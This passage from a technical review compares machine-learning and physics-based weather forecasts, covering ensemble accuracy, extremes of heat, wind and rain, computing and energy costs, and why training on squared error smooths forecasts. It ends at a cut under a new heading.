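Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared wind forecasts from the 50 perturbed members of each ensemble with measurements at 9,246 weather stations around the world from July to November 2025. At every lead time from 1 to 15 days, the CRPS of AIFS ENS was about 4% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble. Neither ensemble had a better CRPS than a forecast consisting of the station's 50 most recent wind readings, mainly because the members were too alike and the measured wind often fell outside their range.

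Kocsis and Baran then corrected both ensembles with simple statistics. One of their methods replaces the 50 members with a bell curve, cut off at zero because wind speed cannot be negative, whose centre and width follow from the ensemble:

centre = a + b² × ensemble mean

width² = c² + d² × ensemble variance

For each station and lead time, Kocsis and Baran fitted a, b, c and d to the previous 60 days. If an ensemble has been too windy at a sheltered station, for example, the fit lowers the centre of the forecast there. After this correction, both ensembles beat the list of recent readings until day 11, and the IFS kept a statistically significant lead only up to day 4 and again on day 15. Most of its original advantage therefore came from local errors that can be removed with two months of station data. Kocsis and Baran suspect that the AIFS's coarser grid is part of the cause.

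Other evidence has favoured the AIFS on wind. *AIFS-CRPS* reported that the machine-learning ensemble forecast wind better than the IFS at stations in the tropics and most of the northern hemisphere. That test covered February to September 2024, before the upgrade that improved the IFS's winds. In October 2025, ECMWF's advisory committee of national weather services also said the AIFS was better on wind, particularly over Europe and flat terrain. AIFS ENS had been running for less than four months by then, so the committee probably based its view largely on single forecasts, where smoothing lowers the RMSE.

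ECMWF replaced both its physics-based system, IFS, and its machine-learning system, AIFS, with new versions on 12 May 2026. Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026) show in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* that the new IFS ensemble is 1–5% better than the previous one on temperature outside the tropics, humidity and cloud near the ground. It is 1–3% worse on wind and rain, partly because ECMWF reduced the ensemble's spread, though it handles days with more than 10 mm of rain better. Clare and colleagues report that AIFS Single improved by the equivalent of three forecast days in the stratosphere, where version 1 had been weak. The new AIFS also forecasts ocean waves, with errors in wave height about 10% below those of the new IFS.

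### Weather services that run both kinds

ECMWF made AIFS Single operational on 25 February 2025 and AIFS ENS on 1 July 2025. NOAA followed on 17 December 2025 with three systems, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). The first, AIGFS, makes single forecasts. NOAA built it by continuing GraphCast's training on analyses from its physics-based model, the GFS, and on ECMWF data. The second, AIGEFS, is an ensemble of 31 forecasts. The third, HGEFS, combines those with the 31 members of NOAA's physics-based ensemble, GEFS.

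Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, find AIGFS generally more accurate than the GFS, though somewhat worse on cyclone intensity. They rate AIGEFS as comparable to GEFS, whereas the launch announcement, as reported in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), credits it with 18 to 24 hours of added skill. Wang and colleagues also find that HGEFS, which pools the two ensembles, outperforms each of them on all major variables. Doubling the number of members would bring part of that gain by itself, but the two ensembles also come from very different models and are less likely to share the same errors. None of these results shows that NOAA's systems are more accurate than the IFS, which is harder to beat than the GFS.

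In May 2026 ECMWF stopped running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet. By then the German and Canadian weather services were also producing real-time machine-learning forecasts, with models called AICON and GEML, and *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) gives this wider choice as one reason for the decision. Another reason was a two-month trial with analyses from the new IFS. The IFS's own forecasts improved, but those from Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet did not, and those from GraphCast and Aurora got worse. GraphCast was the model behind the 90% figure, and a descendant of it runs at NOAA.

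### How the review of extremes chose its studies

A model can have excellent average accuracy worldwide and still forecast rare weather poorly. The widest survey of how well models forecast extremes is the review by Messori and colleagues. On 30 October 2026 they searched the Web of Science database for papers on weather forecasting that mentioned machine learning, data-driven models or AI together with extremes or records. After removing duplicates, they had 646 papers. They kept those that compared machine-learning and physics-based forecasts numerically, covered extremes, dealt with forecasts no more than a few weeks ahead, and included variables tied to extremes at or near the surface. That left 75, and they dropped two more that barely covered extremes. The AI model Claude helped remove duplicates and select papers, under the team's supervision.

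The search excluded preprints, so the review lags behind the field. Most of its evidence concerns single-forecast models from 2022 to 2024, which smooth their forecasts the most, and the review has little on ensembles. Many of the 73 papers also test combinations of machine-learning and physics-based methods.

The review separates record-breaking weather from extremes that the training data contain. Training data from 1979 to 2022 include, for every location, about 800 days hotter than the local 95th percentile and about 160 hotter than the 99th. Messori and colleagues conclude that machine-learning models are competitive on such events, though their advantage is smaller than on average weather.

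### Heat and cold

Machine-learning models do best on temperature. For extreme heat and cold, GraphCast gave proportionally fewer false alarms than HRES at most lead times (higher precision) and missed fewer of the extremes that occurred (higher recall). In a 2024 test under near-operational conditions, Pangu-Weather matched HRES on European winter cold and was significantly better on summer temperatures between the 75th and 90th percentiles, a range that covers warm days more than dangerous ones.

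Olivetti and Messori (2024) examined more extreme temperatures and winds, also in near-operational conditions. According to the review, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were about as accurate as HRES overall. They had smaller errors at short lead times but larger errors after five to seven days, which is consistent with their forecasts becoming smoother over time. Geography mattered as much as lead time. For temperature extremes, the machine-learning models were more accurate than HRES in the tropics but less accurate at higher latitudes and on the eastern sides of ocean basins.

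Training may explain some of this pattern. Developers commonly weight errors by grid-cell area, and on a latitude–longitude grid a cell at 60° north has half the area of one at the equator. An error there counts half as much, so training does less to reduce it. Olivetti and Messori tested the AIFS in 2025 and got similar results. The AIFS beat HRES on temperature and wind extremes in many places, but HRES was more accurate at many points on land, especially at longer lead times.

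*A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024), by Aurora's developers, reports the opposite effect of lead time. It compares Aurora, GraphCast and HRES on extremes of surface wind and temperature in 2022, using increasingly rare thresholds. The machine-learning models improved relative to HRES as lead time increased. Both studies tested GraphCast, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the disagreement, and differences in scoring may contribute.

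Single events have proved an unreliable guide to which approach is more accurate. One study of the Texas freeze of February 2021 found that Aurora matched the GFS a day ahead but was clearly worse a week ahead. Another study of the same storm found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat HRES at several lead times.

Physics-based models can also be persistently wrong about heat. On 30 April 2025, an early heatwave reached France. Lang and Magnusson show that the IFS ensemble was too cool even one day ahead, while AIFS ENS predicted higher and more accurate temperatures from about a week ahead. The IFS also underestimated other warm spells that spring and early summer, and ECMWF did not know why at the time. The AIFS can avoid such an error because it is trained on analyses rather than on IFS forecasts for days ahead.

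There is less evidence on machine-learning ensembles, but it is mostly favourable. GenCast's probabilities for extreme heat, extreme cold and high wind were more accurate than those of ENS. Alet and colleagues found FGN as useful as GenCast for decisions about heat above the 99.99th percentile, and more useful for wind at that level. Both results come from developers testing their own models. Mahesh and colleagues (2025) built very large machine-learning ensembles that flagged extremes about as reliably as ECMWF's index of unusual weather, but trailed ENS by 12 to 18 hours of lead time on overall scores.

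### Strong wind

Machine-learning models often have smaller typical errors in wind forecasts than physics-based models, but they predict weaker peaks. Li and Du (2026) found both patterns in one study of low-level jets, bands of fast wind in the lowest part of the atmosphere, over the South China Sea. Pangu-Weather had a lower RMSE than ECMWF's physics-based model but consistently made the jets too weak and too small, while the physics-based model made them too strong. Averaging the two forecasts cancelled part of the error.

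For large, damaging winter storms on the US East Coast, machine-learning models had up to 20–30% lower RMSE than physics-based models and captured the storms' main air currents 7 to 10 days ahead. In two European winter storms, they matched HRES on how the storms developed and how their fronts were structured. These features are hundreds of kilometres across. Damaging gusts cover much smaller areas, and how the two types of model compare on them depends on the grid.

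### Heavy rain

Fewer studies cover rain, and most of them test single forecasts in one region. Over China, the AIFS had a lower RMSE than the IFS one to five days ahead, but the better model for extreme rain depended on the score used. Over Bangladesh, GraphCast had the lowest RMSE and the highest correlation with observed rain up to three days ahead. But on extreme rain it had a lower critical success index and a larger share of false alarms than both ECMWF's model and the GFS, so a forecaster who chose a model by RMSE would have picked the wrong one for flood warnings. Results for freezing rain and other types of winter precipitation in China are more consistent and favour machine learning.

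Storm Hans struck the southern Alps in April 2025, and gauges recorded as much as 446 mm of rain in 24 hours. According to Lang and Magnusson, both ECMWF ensembles gave early indications of an extreme event and placed the rain well, but they predicted too little of it, especially AIFS ENS. Lang and Magnusson name its coarser grid as a likely cause, because steep terrain concentrates the heaviest rain in areas much smaller than a 30 km cell.

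FuXi-Extreme offers some evidence that adding detail improves forecasts of extremes. It uses a second network to add realistic fine-scale structure to the smooth surface fields from the machine-learning model FuXi. In global tests, it beat both FuXi and HRES on extreme rain, wind and temperature, as measured by scores that count hits and false alarms.

### What regional models change

A finer grid improves forecasts of peaks much more than it improves average accuracy. ECMWF runs an experimental version of the IFS with 4.4 km cells, half the usual width. Haiden and colleagues found that its temperature and wind errors were only a few per cent smaller than the standard version's. The AIFS improves on the standard IFS by more than this on average, although its grid is three times as coarse.

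The results are different for peak winds. Bris, a Norwegian machine-learning model with a mesh that is fine over the Nordic countries and coarse elsewhere, forecast strong winds over Norway better than the IFS. But it forecast the very strongest winds less well than MEPS, the physics-based regional model of the Nordic weather services. In Storm Poly, Bris missed the worst winds near the storm's centre and violated some of the physical balances that link wind and pressure. Over California, the regional physics-based model West-WRF forecast wind clearly better than the global models of either kind.

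Regional machine-learning models have done better on rain. One with a 6 km grid captured the extreme rain of atmospheric rivers more accurately than both the IFS and the 31 km global model it was derived from, and it was competitive with West-WRF. FuXi's rain forecasts over China, refined to 1 km, beat those of HRES, although every model in that test, including HRES, underestimated the most intense rain. Whether physics-based models are better at predicting peaks therefore depends on the grids being compared. They are often better than a global machine-learning model with 28 km cells. They have so far also been better than regional machine-learning models for the strongest winds, but it is unclear whether they are better for heavy rain.

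Several groups combine the two methods, using a machine-learning model for the large-scale flow and a physics-based model for the detail. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran the regional model WRF twice, taking the surrounding weather first from the physics-based GFS and then from the machine-learning model Pangu-Weather. Forecasts of 400 mm of rain were useful up to 3 days ahead with the GFS and up to 8.5 days ahead with Pangu-Weather. Canadian researchers adjusted the large-scale winds in their global physics-based model towards GraphCast's, which made the forecasts more accurate without losing fine detail.

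A larger group of studies uses machine learning to correct finished physics-based forecasts. At the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, this cut HRES's errors over mountainous terrain by 48% for temperature and 29% for wind speed. Such studies usually compare the corrected forecast with the raw one, so they show how much correction helps but not which model is better to correct. Kocsis and Baran corrected machine-learning and physics-based forecasts in the same way and found almost no difference between them for wind beyond the fourth day.

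## What does each kind of forecast cost?

Published estimates of how much cheaper machine-learning forecasts are than physics-based ones range from about ten times to more than a thousand times. Much of the variation comes from what each estimate includes. A machine-learning model needs a lot of computing for training and very little for each forecast afterwards. A physics-based model needs no training, but each forecast uses thousands of processor cores for most of an hour, and an ensemble takes 50 times as much computing. The best-known estimates leave out the cost of the observations, data assimilation and reanalysis that the forecasts depend on.

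All the energy figures are rough. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, found that no operational weather system of either kind has published measurements of the energy its forecasts use. They estimated energy use for several machine-learning models by multiplying the running time by 70% of the chip's rated power. These estimates leave out cooling and the rest of the computer, so the true figures are higher.

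### Training

Developers often report training in device-days, the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran. The chips below differ in speed, so the totals are only roughly comparable. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks.

| Model | Forecast type | Training, in device-days |
|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model (2022) | Single | 5.5 (A100 GPU) |
| GraphCast | Single | 896 (TPU v4) |
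| Pangu-Weather | Single | About 12,300 (V100 GPU) |
| AIFS, early 2024 version | Single | About 450 (A100 GPU) |
| GenCast | Ensemble | 160 (TPU v5) |
| AIFS-CRPS, the basis of AIFS ENS | Ensemble | 896 (H100 GPU) |
| FGN | Ensemble | 1,960 (TPU v5p and v6e) |
| Sonny-ENS | Ensemble | 2.7 (A40 GPU) |

*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) lists only 490 device-days for FGN, but Alet and colleagues give that figure for each of FGN's four networks. Colfescu and colleagues put training energy at about 37 kWh for Keisler's model, 2,900 kWh for GraphCast and 62,000 kWh for Pangu-Weather. *Diffusion-LAM* (2025) cites an estimate that training FourCastNet took about as much energy as one ten-day, 50-member physics-based ensemble forecast.

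These totals cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. Developers also have to repeat part of the training. For its 2026 upgrade of AIGFS, the National Weather Service fine-tuned the model again on four years of analyses, and ECMWF retrained the AIFS when the IFS changed.

Judging by Sonny-ENS, a model may no longer need much computing to train to get good average scores. In tests on 2022, it had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96% of 570 targets. But it started from ERA5, while ECMWF's ensemble started from the operational analysis. When Cheon started Sonny-ENS from an operational analysis too, its day-1 CRPS got 9–14% worse, though the difference almost disappeared after day 10. Its grid spacing is 1.5 degrees, or about 170 km, far too coarse to resolve the core of a hurricane. FGN, which has a much finer grid and took several hundred times as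 many device-days to train, had a CRPS 6.3% better than Sonny-ENS's.

### Running one forecast

GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU. Colfescu and colleagues estimate that the first five days use 0.0011 kWh, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for about seven minutes. FGN takes just under a minute to produce one 15-day ensemble member, while GenCast takes about eight minutes because it makes many passes per step.

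The often repeated claim that machine-learning forecasts use 1,000 times less energy than physics-based ones comes from ECMWF. When it launched AIFS Single in February 2025, ECMWF (2025) reported a reduction of about that size "for making a forecast". ECMWF (2025) gave the same figure for AIFS ENS that July, and added that AIFS ENS was over ten times faster than the physics-based system. ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* words the claim more cautiously, as "up to 1,000 times". The figure covers running a trained model from an existing analysis, but not training or data assimilation, and it compares a machine-learning model on a grid of about 30 km with a physics-based model on a 9 km grid.

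NOAA's figures for its December 2025 launch have similar limits. According to Wang and colleagues, a 16-day AIGFS forecast uses about 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based GFS and is four times faster. The launch announcement, as carried by insideHPC, described this as "up to 99.7% less computing resources". CBS News reported that the forecast takes about 40 minutes and, citing NOAA's Kleist, that the percentages exclude training.

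Much of the speed comes from the hardware. Subich (2024), in *Why are machine learning forecast systems so fast?*, timed one-day forecasts from GraphCast and from GEM, Canada's physics-based model. GEM needed 530 seconds of calculation on 80 processor cores and GraphCast 3.1 seconds on one GPU, which makes GraphCast about 170 times faster. That advantage is the product of three factors:

170 ≈ 1.4 (fewer operations) × 4.9 (better use of the processor) × 26 (the GPU)

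GraphCast performed 110 trillion arithmetic operations and the physics-based model GEM performed 150 trillion, so the network did not greatly reduce the amount of calculation. GEM spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, and moving it unchanged to a GPU would not bring the same gain. Physics-based models can still benefit from GPUs. Colfescu and colleagues cite a version of the ICON model that runs 5.5 times faster on them.

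Reading and writing files reduces GraphCast's advantage further. With those steps included, GraphCast took 25 seconds and GEM took 596, about 24 times as long. On the same 80 cores as GEM, GraphCast took 103 seconds per forecast day, or nearly half an hour for 16 days. AIGFS is derived from GraphCast and takes 40 minutes, which suggests that NOAA runs it on ordinary processors.

### The cost of a 50-member ensemble

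ECMWF's two ensembles are a good test case because they share an analysis. Colfescu and colleagues report that one 15-day IFS forecast on the 9 km grid takes about 52 minutes on 64 nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer. Fifty members therefore need about 2,800 node-hours. Running them all at once would occupy 3,200 nodes, and ECMWF's whole machine has 7,680 main nodes (ECMWF, 2024). Assuming each node draws 0.5 kW, the ensemble uses about 1,400 kWh.

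AIFS Single takes a little under four minutes to produce a 15-day forecast on one GPU, so 50 members at that speed would take about three hours. If the GPU draws 0.4 kW, they would use about 1.25 kWh. The ratio is then about 1,100, in line with ECMWF's claim, but different assumptions about power could easily halve or double the ratio.

Training accounts for more of the machine-learning ensemble's energy use than running it does. Training AIFS-CRPS took 896 GPU-days, which at 0.7 kW per GPU is about 15,000 kWh, or about 10 kWh per ensemble if spread over a year of four ensembles a day. Both ensembles also need data assimilation. ECMWF says some of its assimilation procedures are computationally expensive but does not give their share of its computing, so the last two rows of the table assume that assimilation uses 10% or 50% as much energy as the physics-based ensemble.

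| Costs counted | Physics-based ensemble | Machine-learning ensemble | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running only | 1,400 kWh | 1.25 kWh | 1,100 |
| Running and training | 1,400 kWh | 12 kWh | 120 |
| The same, plus assimilation at 10% | 1,540 kWh | 152 kWh | 10 |
| The same, plus assimilation at 50% | 2,100 kWh | 712 kWh | 3 |

Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* that machine-learning models need 21 to 1,273 times less energy than a physics-based one over a year of use, including training. The second row is consistent with this estimate. They limit their conclusion to low-resolution forecasts.

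Which row of the table matters depends on the decision being made. A weather centre that already produces analyses can add a machine-learning ensemble at almost no extra cost. If it replaced its physics-based ensemble, it would still have to run data assimilation, so its total cost would fall by much less than a factor of 1,000. The table leaves out the satellites and other instruments, the production of ERA5, and the years spent developing the physics-based model.

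ECMWF is still buying computers for both methods. In the tender for its next supercomputer, ECMWF (2025) asks for nodes for machine learning and nodes for physics-based simulation, and it expects the simulation nodes to use ordinary processors. Computing and its cooling account for about 95% of the centre's energy use.

### Differences in what the forecasts contain

The two ensembles deliver different products. The IFS calculates each upper-air variable at about 900 million points (6.6 million on each of 137 levels), while the AIFS calculates it at about 7 million. The IFS also simulates the ocean and uses far shorter time steps than the AIFS's six hours. GEM, for comparison, has a 15-minute time step and tracks about 200 variables internally.

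The amount of computation a physics-based model needs depends heavily on its grid spacing. Halving the spacing quadruples the number of air columns and requires time steps about half as long, so the computation increases roughly eightfold. By that rule, an IFS ensemble on the AIFS's 31 km grid would need about a fortieth as much computation as the 9 km version, and the running-cost ratio of 1,100 would fall below 30.

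NOAA's figures show a similar pattern. AIGFS, on a 0.25-degree grid, needs 0.3% of the computing resources of GFS, which runs on a finer 13 km grid. When Wang and colleagues compared AIGEFS with its physics-based counterpart at the same resolution, it needed about 9%, a reduction of about 11-fold rather than 330-fold.

Comparing the two models on the same grid can be unfair to the AIFS, because a 31 km version of the IFS would be less accurate than the 9 km one, which the AIFS already beats on most variables. Someone who wants next week's temperature gets the full saving in computing over the 9 km IFS. That saving is less relevant to a forecaster who needs gusts in a mountain valley, because the AIFS does not resolve them.

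### What cheap forecasts make possible

Machine-learning models need little computing per forecast, so they can run much larger ensembles. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, there is a 60% chance that none of 50 independent members will show it. With 7,424 members, about 74 should show it. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (Mahesh, 2024) describes ensembles of 1,000 to 10,000 members as infeasible with physics-based models. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) describes a machine-learning ensemble of 7,424 members, started on each of the 92 days of summer 2023. It gave narrower uncertainty ranges for extreme temperatures and included heat extremes that smaller ensembles missed. At the AIFS's energy use per member, one such ensemble would use about 190 kWh, less than a seventh of the estimate for 50 IFS members.

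Storage then becomes a problem. Saving all 74 of the model's variables every six hours for 15 days would take roughly 140 terabytes per starting date, and the team saved only some of the variables. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) acknowledges that forecasters may lack the resources to produce and analyse huge ensembles for every point on the globe. Larger ensembles can also use up the energy savings, since one with 50,000 members would use about as much energy as the 50-member physics-based ensemble.

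Hurricane forecasters want more members for similar reasons. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett expects that forecasters may soon have thousands of possible outcomes for a storm's track, intensity and hazards. Faster models can also deliver forecasts sooner, though they still can't start until the analysis is ready.

Weather services without a supercomputer can now run their own global ensembles. East Africa's regional climate centre, ICPAC, runs one with ECMWF's model and free data. According to ICPAC's *ECMWF AIFS Ensemble Forecasting with GPU Cloud Computing* (2025), the centre prepares the starting data on a cheap rented computer, rents a GPU only to run the 50 members, and shuts it down as soon as the output is uploaded. The forecasts extend to 33 days.

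These services still depend on other institutions even when they have access to a model. ICPAC relies on ECMWF for both the trained model and the analysis. Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* that institutions in the Global North build almost all the leading models, and that inequalities also persist in data and in checking the forecasts. A service with few weather stations may produce a forecast cheaply but have little means of checking its local accuracy. People also need advice they can act on, so a training programme described in the University of Chicago's *Weather forecasting training program brings the power of AI* works with agriculture ministries to tailor forecasts to small farmers.

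### Why more members do not remove bias

A larger ensemble reduces sampling error, the part of the error that comes from having too few members. For the ensemble mean, it is approximately

sampling error = spread of the members / √(number of members)

Suppose a cyclone's possible peak winds average 100 knots with a standard deviation of 15, but the model's ensemble members average 80 with the same standard deviation. Increasing the ensemble from 50 members to 7,424 reduces the sampling error of the mean from about 2 knots to less than 0.2, but the mean is still about 20 knots too low.

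The model also underestimates the chance of a category 4 hurricane (at least 113 knots). If the winds follow a bell curve, the true chance is about 19%, but the model gives 1.4%. An ensemble of 50 members would probably include one such storm or none, while one of 7,424 would include about 100. The larger ensemble would show that such a storm was possible, but it would still understate the chance by a factor of about 14. Correcting this requires outside evidence about the model's past errors, such as a comparison with best tracks.

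## What goes wrong as forecasts reach further ahead?

All forecasts lose accuracy with lead time, because small errors in the analysis grow. A forecast can deteriorate in other ways too. Its storms may become too weak on average, and its maps may lose the contrasts of real weather. The mean squared error, which is the square of the RMSE, splits into three parts that match these faults:

mean squared error = bias² + (F − O)² + 2 × F × O × (1 − r)

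F is the standard deviation of the forecasts, O is the standard deviation of the outcomes, and r is the correlation between the two. The first part of the error comes from bias, the second from lost variability, and the third is random error, which grows as r falls. In the IFS, mostly the random error grows. Deterministic machine-learning models limit random error by reducing F, which means their forecasts vary less.

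### Why minimising squared error smooths the weather

Suppose a cyclone's winds three days from now are equally likely to be 60 or 140 knots. For a forecast of c knots, the average squared error is

½(60 − c)² + ½(140 − c)² = 1,600 + (100 − c)²

If the wind is equally likely to be 60 or 140 knots, a forecast of 100 knots has the smallest average squared error (1,600). A forecast of 140 knots would be exactly right half the time, but its average squared error is twice as large (3,200). Training on squared error therefore pushes a network towards 100 knots, a wind that will not occur. Huawei trained Pangu-Weather on absolute error instead, which favours the median. That doesn't help here, because every forecast from 60 to 140 knots has the same average absolute error.

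The same reasoning shows how much variability the best forecast should lose. Express the weather as standardised anomalies, meaning departures from normal divided by their standard deviation. Take the best available forecast, scale it so that it varies as much as the weather does, and call its correlation with the outcome r. Multiplying this forecast by a number a gives

average squared error = 1 − 2ar + a²

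which is smallest when a equals r. The forecast with the lowest error therefore has only r times the natural amplitude and r² of the natural variance.

| Correlation r | Variance kept | RMSE of the damped forecast | RMSE at full amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.95 | 1.18 |

At short lead times r is close to 1, and damping changes little. When r falls to 0.6, the damped forecast has an RMSE about 11% lower than the full-amplitude forecast, but it has lost almost two-thirds of the variance. Small features become unpredictable sooner than large ones, so a network trained this way removes fine detail first and leaves the broad pattern of highs and lows nearly intact.

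Damping weakens forecasts of strong events the most. If the correlation r between forecast and outcome is 0.6 and the weather follows a bell curve, a damped forecast of an event three standard deviations above normal averages only 1.1 standard deviations. A full-amplitude forecast averages 1.8, which is also too low because nobody can foresee every extreme, but its individual values vary as widely as the weather.

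### How much smoothing there is

ECMWF tracks the loss of variability using forecast activity, the standard deviation of a forecast's departures from the normal climate. Ideally, a forecast's activity matches that of the analysis. *Accuracy versus activity* (Ben Bouallègue, 2024) compared several models' forecasts of 500 hPa height in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. All the machine-learning models had less activity than the analysis, and most were more accurate than the IFS, especially at longer lead times. The AIFS's activity stayed roughly level from day 1 to day 10.

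A power spectrum gives more detail by splitting a map into waves of different lengths and showing how much energy each wavelength contains. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) compares the spectra of Pangu-Weather and IFS forecasts. The IFS spectrum hardly changed from 12 hours to five days. Pangu-Weather had too little energy at wavelengths below about 500–700 km and lost more as the forecast went on, mostly in the first 24 hours. Bonavita puts Pangu-Weather's effective resolution nearer to those wavelengths than to its 28 km grid spacing.

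Averaging over possible outcomes explains only part of this. If it explained everything, Pangu-Weather's spectrum should resemble that of the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. At 12 to 24 hours, the ensemble mean still had nearly all the detail of the analysis, while Pangu-Weather had already lost much of it. At five days, the ensemble mean was considerably more accurate than Pangu-Weather and had lost more energy in large weather systems. Something besides the error measure must therefore remove detail early on. In *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig list limited network capacity and the coarser mesh inside many models as further causes.

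ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* reports that AIFS Single loses energy at scales below 1,000 km. The loss increases slightly with lead time, though it has shrunk with successive versions. As a result, software that detects fronts by their temperature contrast finds a shorter total length of front as the forecast goes on. The averaging is especially clear in cloud cover. Under a sheet of low cloud, the sky at a given place is usually either completely covered or clear, but the AIFS tends to forecast partial cover, which the IFS usually does not.

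Smoothing lowers the RMSE partly by avoiding the double penalty, so some of the machine-learning models' lead might come from smoothing. Bonavita (2024) tested this by comparing GraphCast with the IFS and with a filtered version of the IFS. Filtering explained most of GraphCast's advantage for wind and humidity, but little of it for pressure patterns and temperature. This fits the comparison of ECMWF's two ensembles at weather stations, where smoothing does not improve the score in this way and the machine-learning ensemble did better on temperature but worse on wind.

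### Rollout training

Training a network to predict only six hours ahead does little to make its forecasts smooth, because most of the weather is predictable over six hours. But its forecasts soon contain small errors unlike anything in its training data, and these build up as each forecast becomes the input for the next. To address this, rollout training runs the network on its own forecasts for a set number of steps, then adjusts it to reduce the average error over all the steps. For AIFS Single, ECMWF gradually lengthened the sequence from 12 to 72 hours.

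The network becomes better at handling its own imperfect output, but its forecasts also become smoother. A small feature that is correct at six hours may be in the wrong place by 72 hours and add to the error. The network can lower the average error by weakening such features from the start. Philippé and colleagues measured this effect in the three versions of the AIFS they trained, again using the height of the 500 hPa surface in the northern hemisphere.

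| Training | Accuracy compared with the IFS | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | Increasingly worse with lead time | Low at first, then close to normal |
| Fine-tuning without rollout | Clearly better | Highest of all |
| Fine-tuning with rollout | Much better, especially at long lead times | Reduced |

In the same experiment, Philippé and colleagues found that rollout made tropical cyclones much too weak. Developers setting the rollout length therefore have to choose between lower average errors and realistic storms.

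The Chinese model FuXi went furthest in reducing average errors. It consists of three networks in sequence, one for each five-day period up to day 15. In the summer of 2023, ECMWF found that FuXi had lower RMSE and lower activity than the IFS and other machine-learning models for temperature at 850 hPa from day 5 to day 10. After day 5 its forecasts resembled an ensemble mean, which ECMWF already produced. According to Ben Bouallègue, ECMWF removed FuXi from its public charts for that reason.

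### Storms of the middle latitudes

Midlatitude cyclones are the low-pressure storms that bring most of the damaging winter winds to Europe and much of North America. They are far larger than hurricanes, so a 28 km grid should represent them fairly well. *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues, 2026) compared the IFS's single forecast with seven machine-learning models over one extended winter, from October 2023 to March 2024.

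The team at the University of Reading ran a ten-day forecast with each model every day, 183 in all. A tracking program located the storms by the rotation of the air about 1.5 km above the ground and found 1,008 of them in ECMWF's analyses. A forecast storm counted as a match if it stayed within four degrees (about 440 km) of the real one for its first 24 hours and had formed by day 3. The IFS matched 70% of storms and the machine-learning models matched 63–71%, so the results don't depend on a few easy cases.

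The machine-learning models predicted storm positions about as well as the IFS out to day 10, though the AIFS and FuXi did better from day 4 to day 8. By day 10, every model's average position error exceeded 1,100 km. Most of this error was random, and storms were about as likely to pass to the left of the forecast track as to the right.

Intensity was different, as the table shows.

| | IFS | AIFS, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNetV2 | Aurora, FengWu, FuXi |
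|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | Almost unbiased to day 7 | Almost unbiased to day 7 | Increasingly too slow from day 4 |
| Bias in central pressure | Close to zero to day 8 | Up to 5 hPa too high by day 10 | About 10 hPa too high by day 10 |
| Average error in peak wind at day 10 | 3–4 m/s | 4–5 m/s | About 10 m/s for Aurora and FengWu |

According to the study's summary, the pressure bias, which makes storms too weak, is more than 5 hPa at day 10, but the seven models clearly fall into two groups. In the better group, the pressure errors were similar in average size to the IFS's, but they tended to make storms too weak, while the IFS's errors cancelled out.

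Peak winds were too weak in all seven models only six hours into the forecast, whereas the IFS showed no such bias. Part of the shortfall comes from the grid. Wind errors fell by 1.5–3 metres per second when Dacre and colleagues compared the forecasts with ERA5, whose grid is similar to the models'. But even the better models' peak winds were 1–1.5 metres per second too low. Damage rises roughly with the cube of wind speed, so forecasting 24 metres per second instead of 25 underestimates damage by about 12%. The pressure bias was the same against ERA5 as against the finer analysis, which suggests the grid was not its main cause.

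The comparison was not quite even, because the machine-learning models started from ERA5 and the IFS started from its own, more detailed analysis. The extra detail may have helped the IFS with winds on the first day. But Bonavita estimates that the later observations in ERA5 add about six hours of skill, so the track results may make the machine-learning models look better than they are. Neither difference readily explains why the pressure bias keeps growing for ten days.

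The figures for the longest lead times are the least certain. The study had more than 3,000 matches on day 2 but fewer than 500 by day 7, and many of them involved the same storm in successive forecasts. It also covered only deterministic models, including a version of the AIFS older than the operational ones.

### Biases that grow in physics-based models

The IFS's good result for midlatitude cyclones does not hold for all physics-based models, or even for all versions of the IFS. Dacre and colleagues note that an IFS version from about 2007, with a roughly 25 km grid, also moved these storms too slowly. They suspect that the older system's treatment of friction near the ground was partly responsible. In the tropics, random errors grow more slowly than in the middle latitudes, and Bonavita notes that large-scale systematic errors make up more of the total error there.

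Over several weeks, this kind of bias becomes a major problem. A physics-based model starts from an analysis close to the real atmosphere but drifts towards its own climate, which may be too warm, too dry or too calm in a given region. Weather services estimate the drift by running the same model on many past dates, then subtract it from the current forecast. This removes much of the bias but doesn't reduce random error. It also can't restore detail to a smoothed map, because an average correction doesn't show where the missing peaks belong.

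### How ensembles keep the detail

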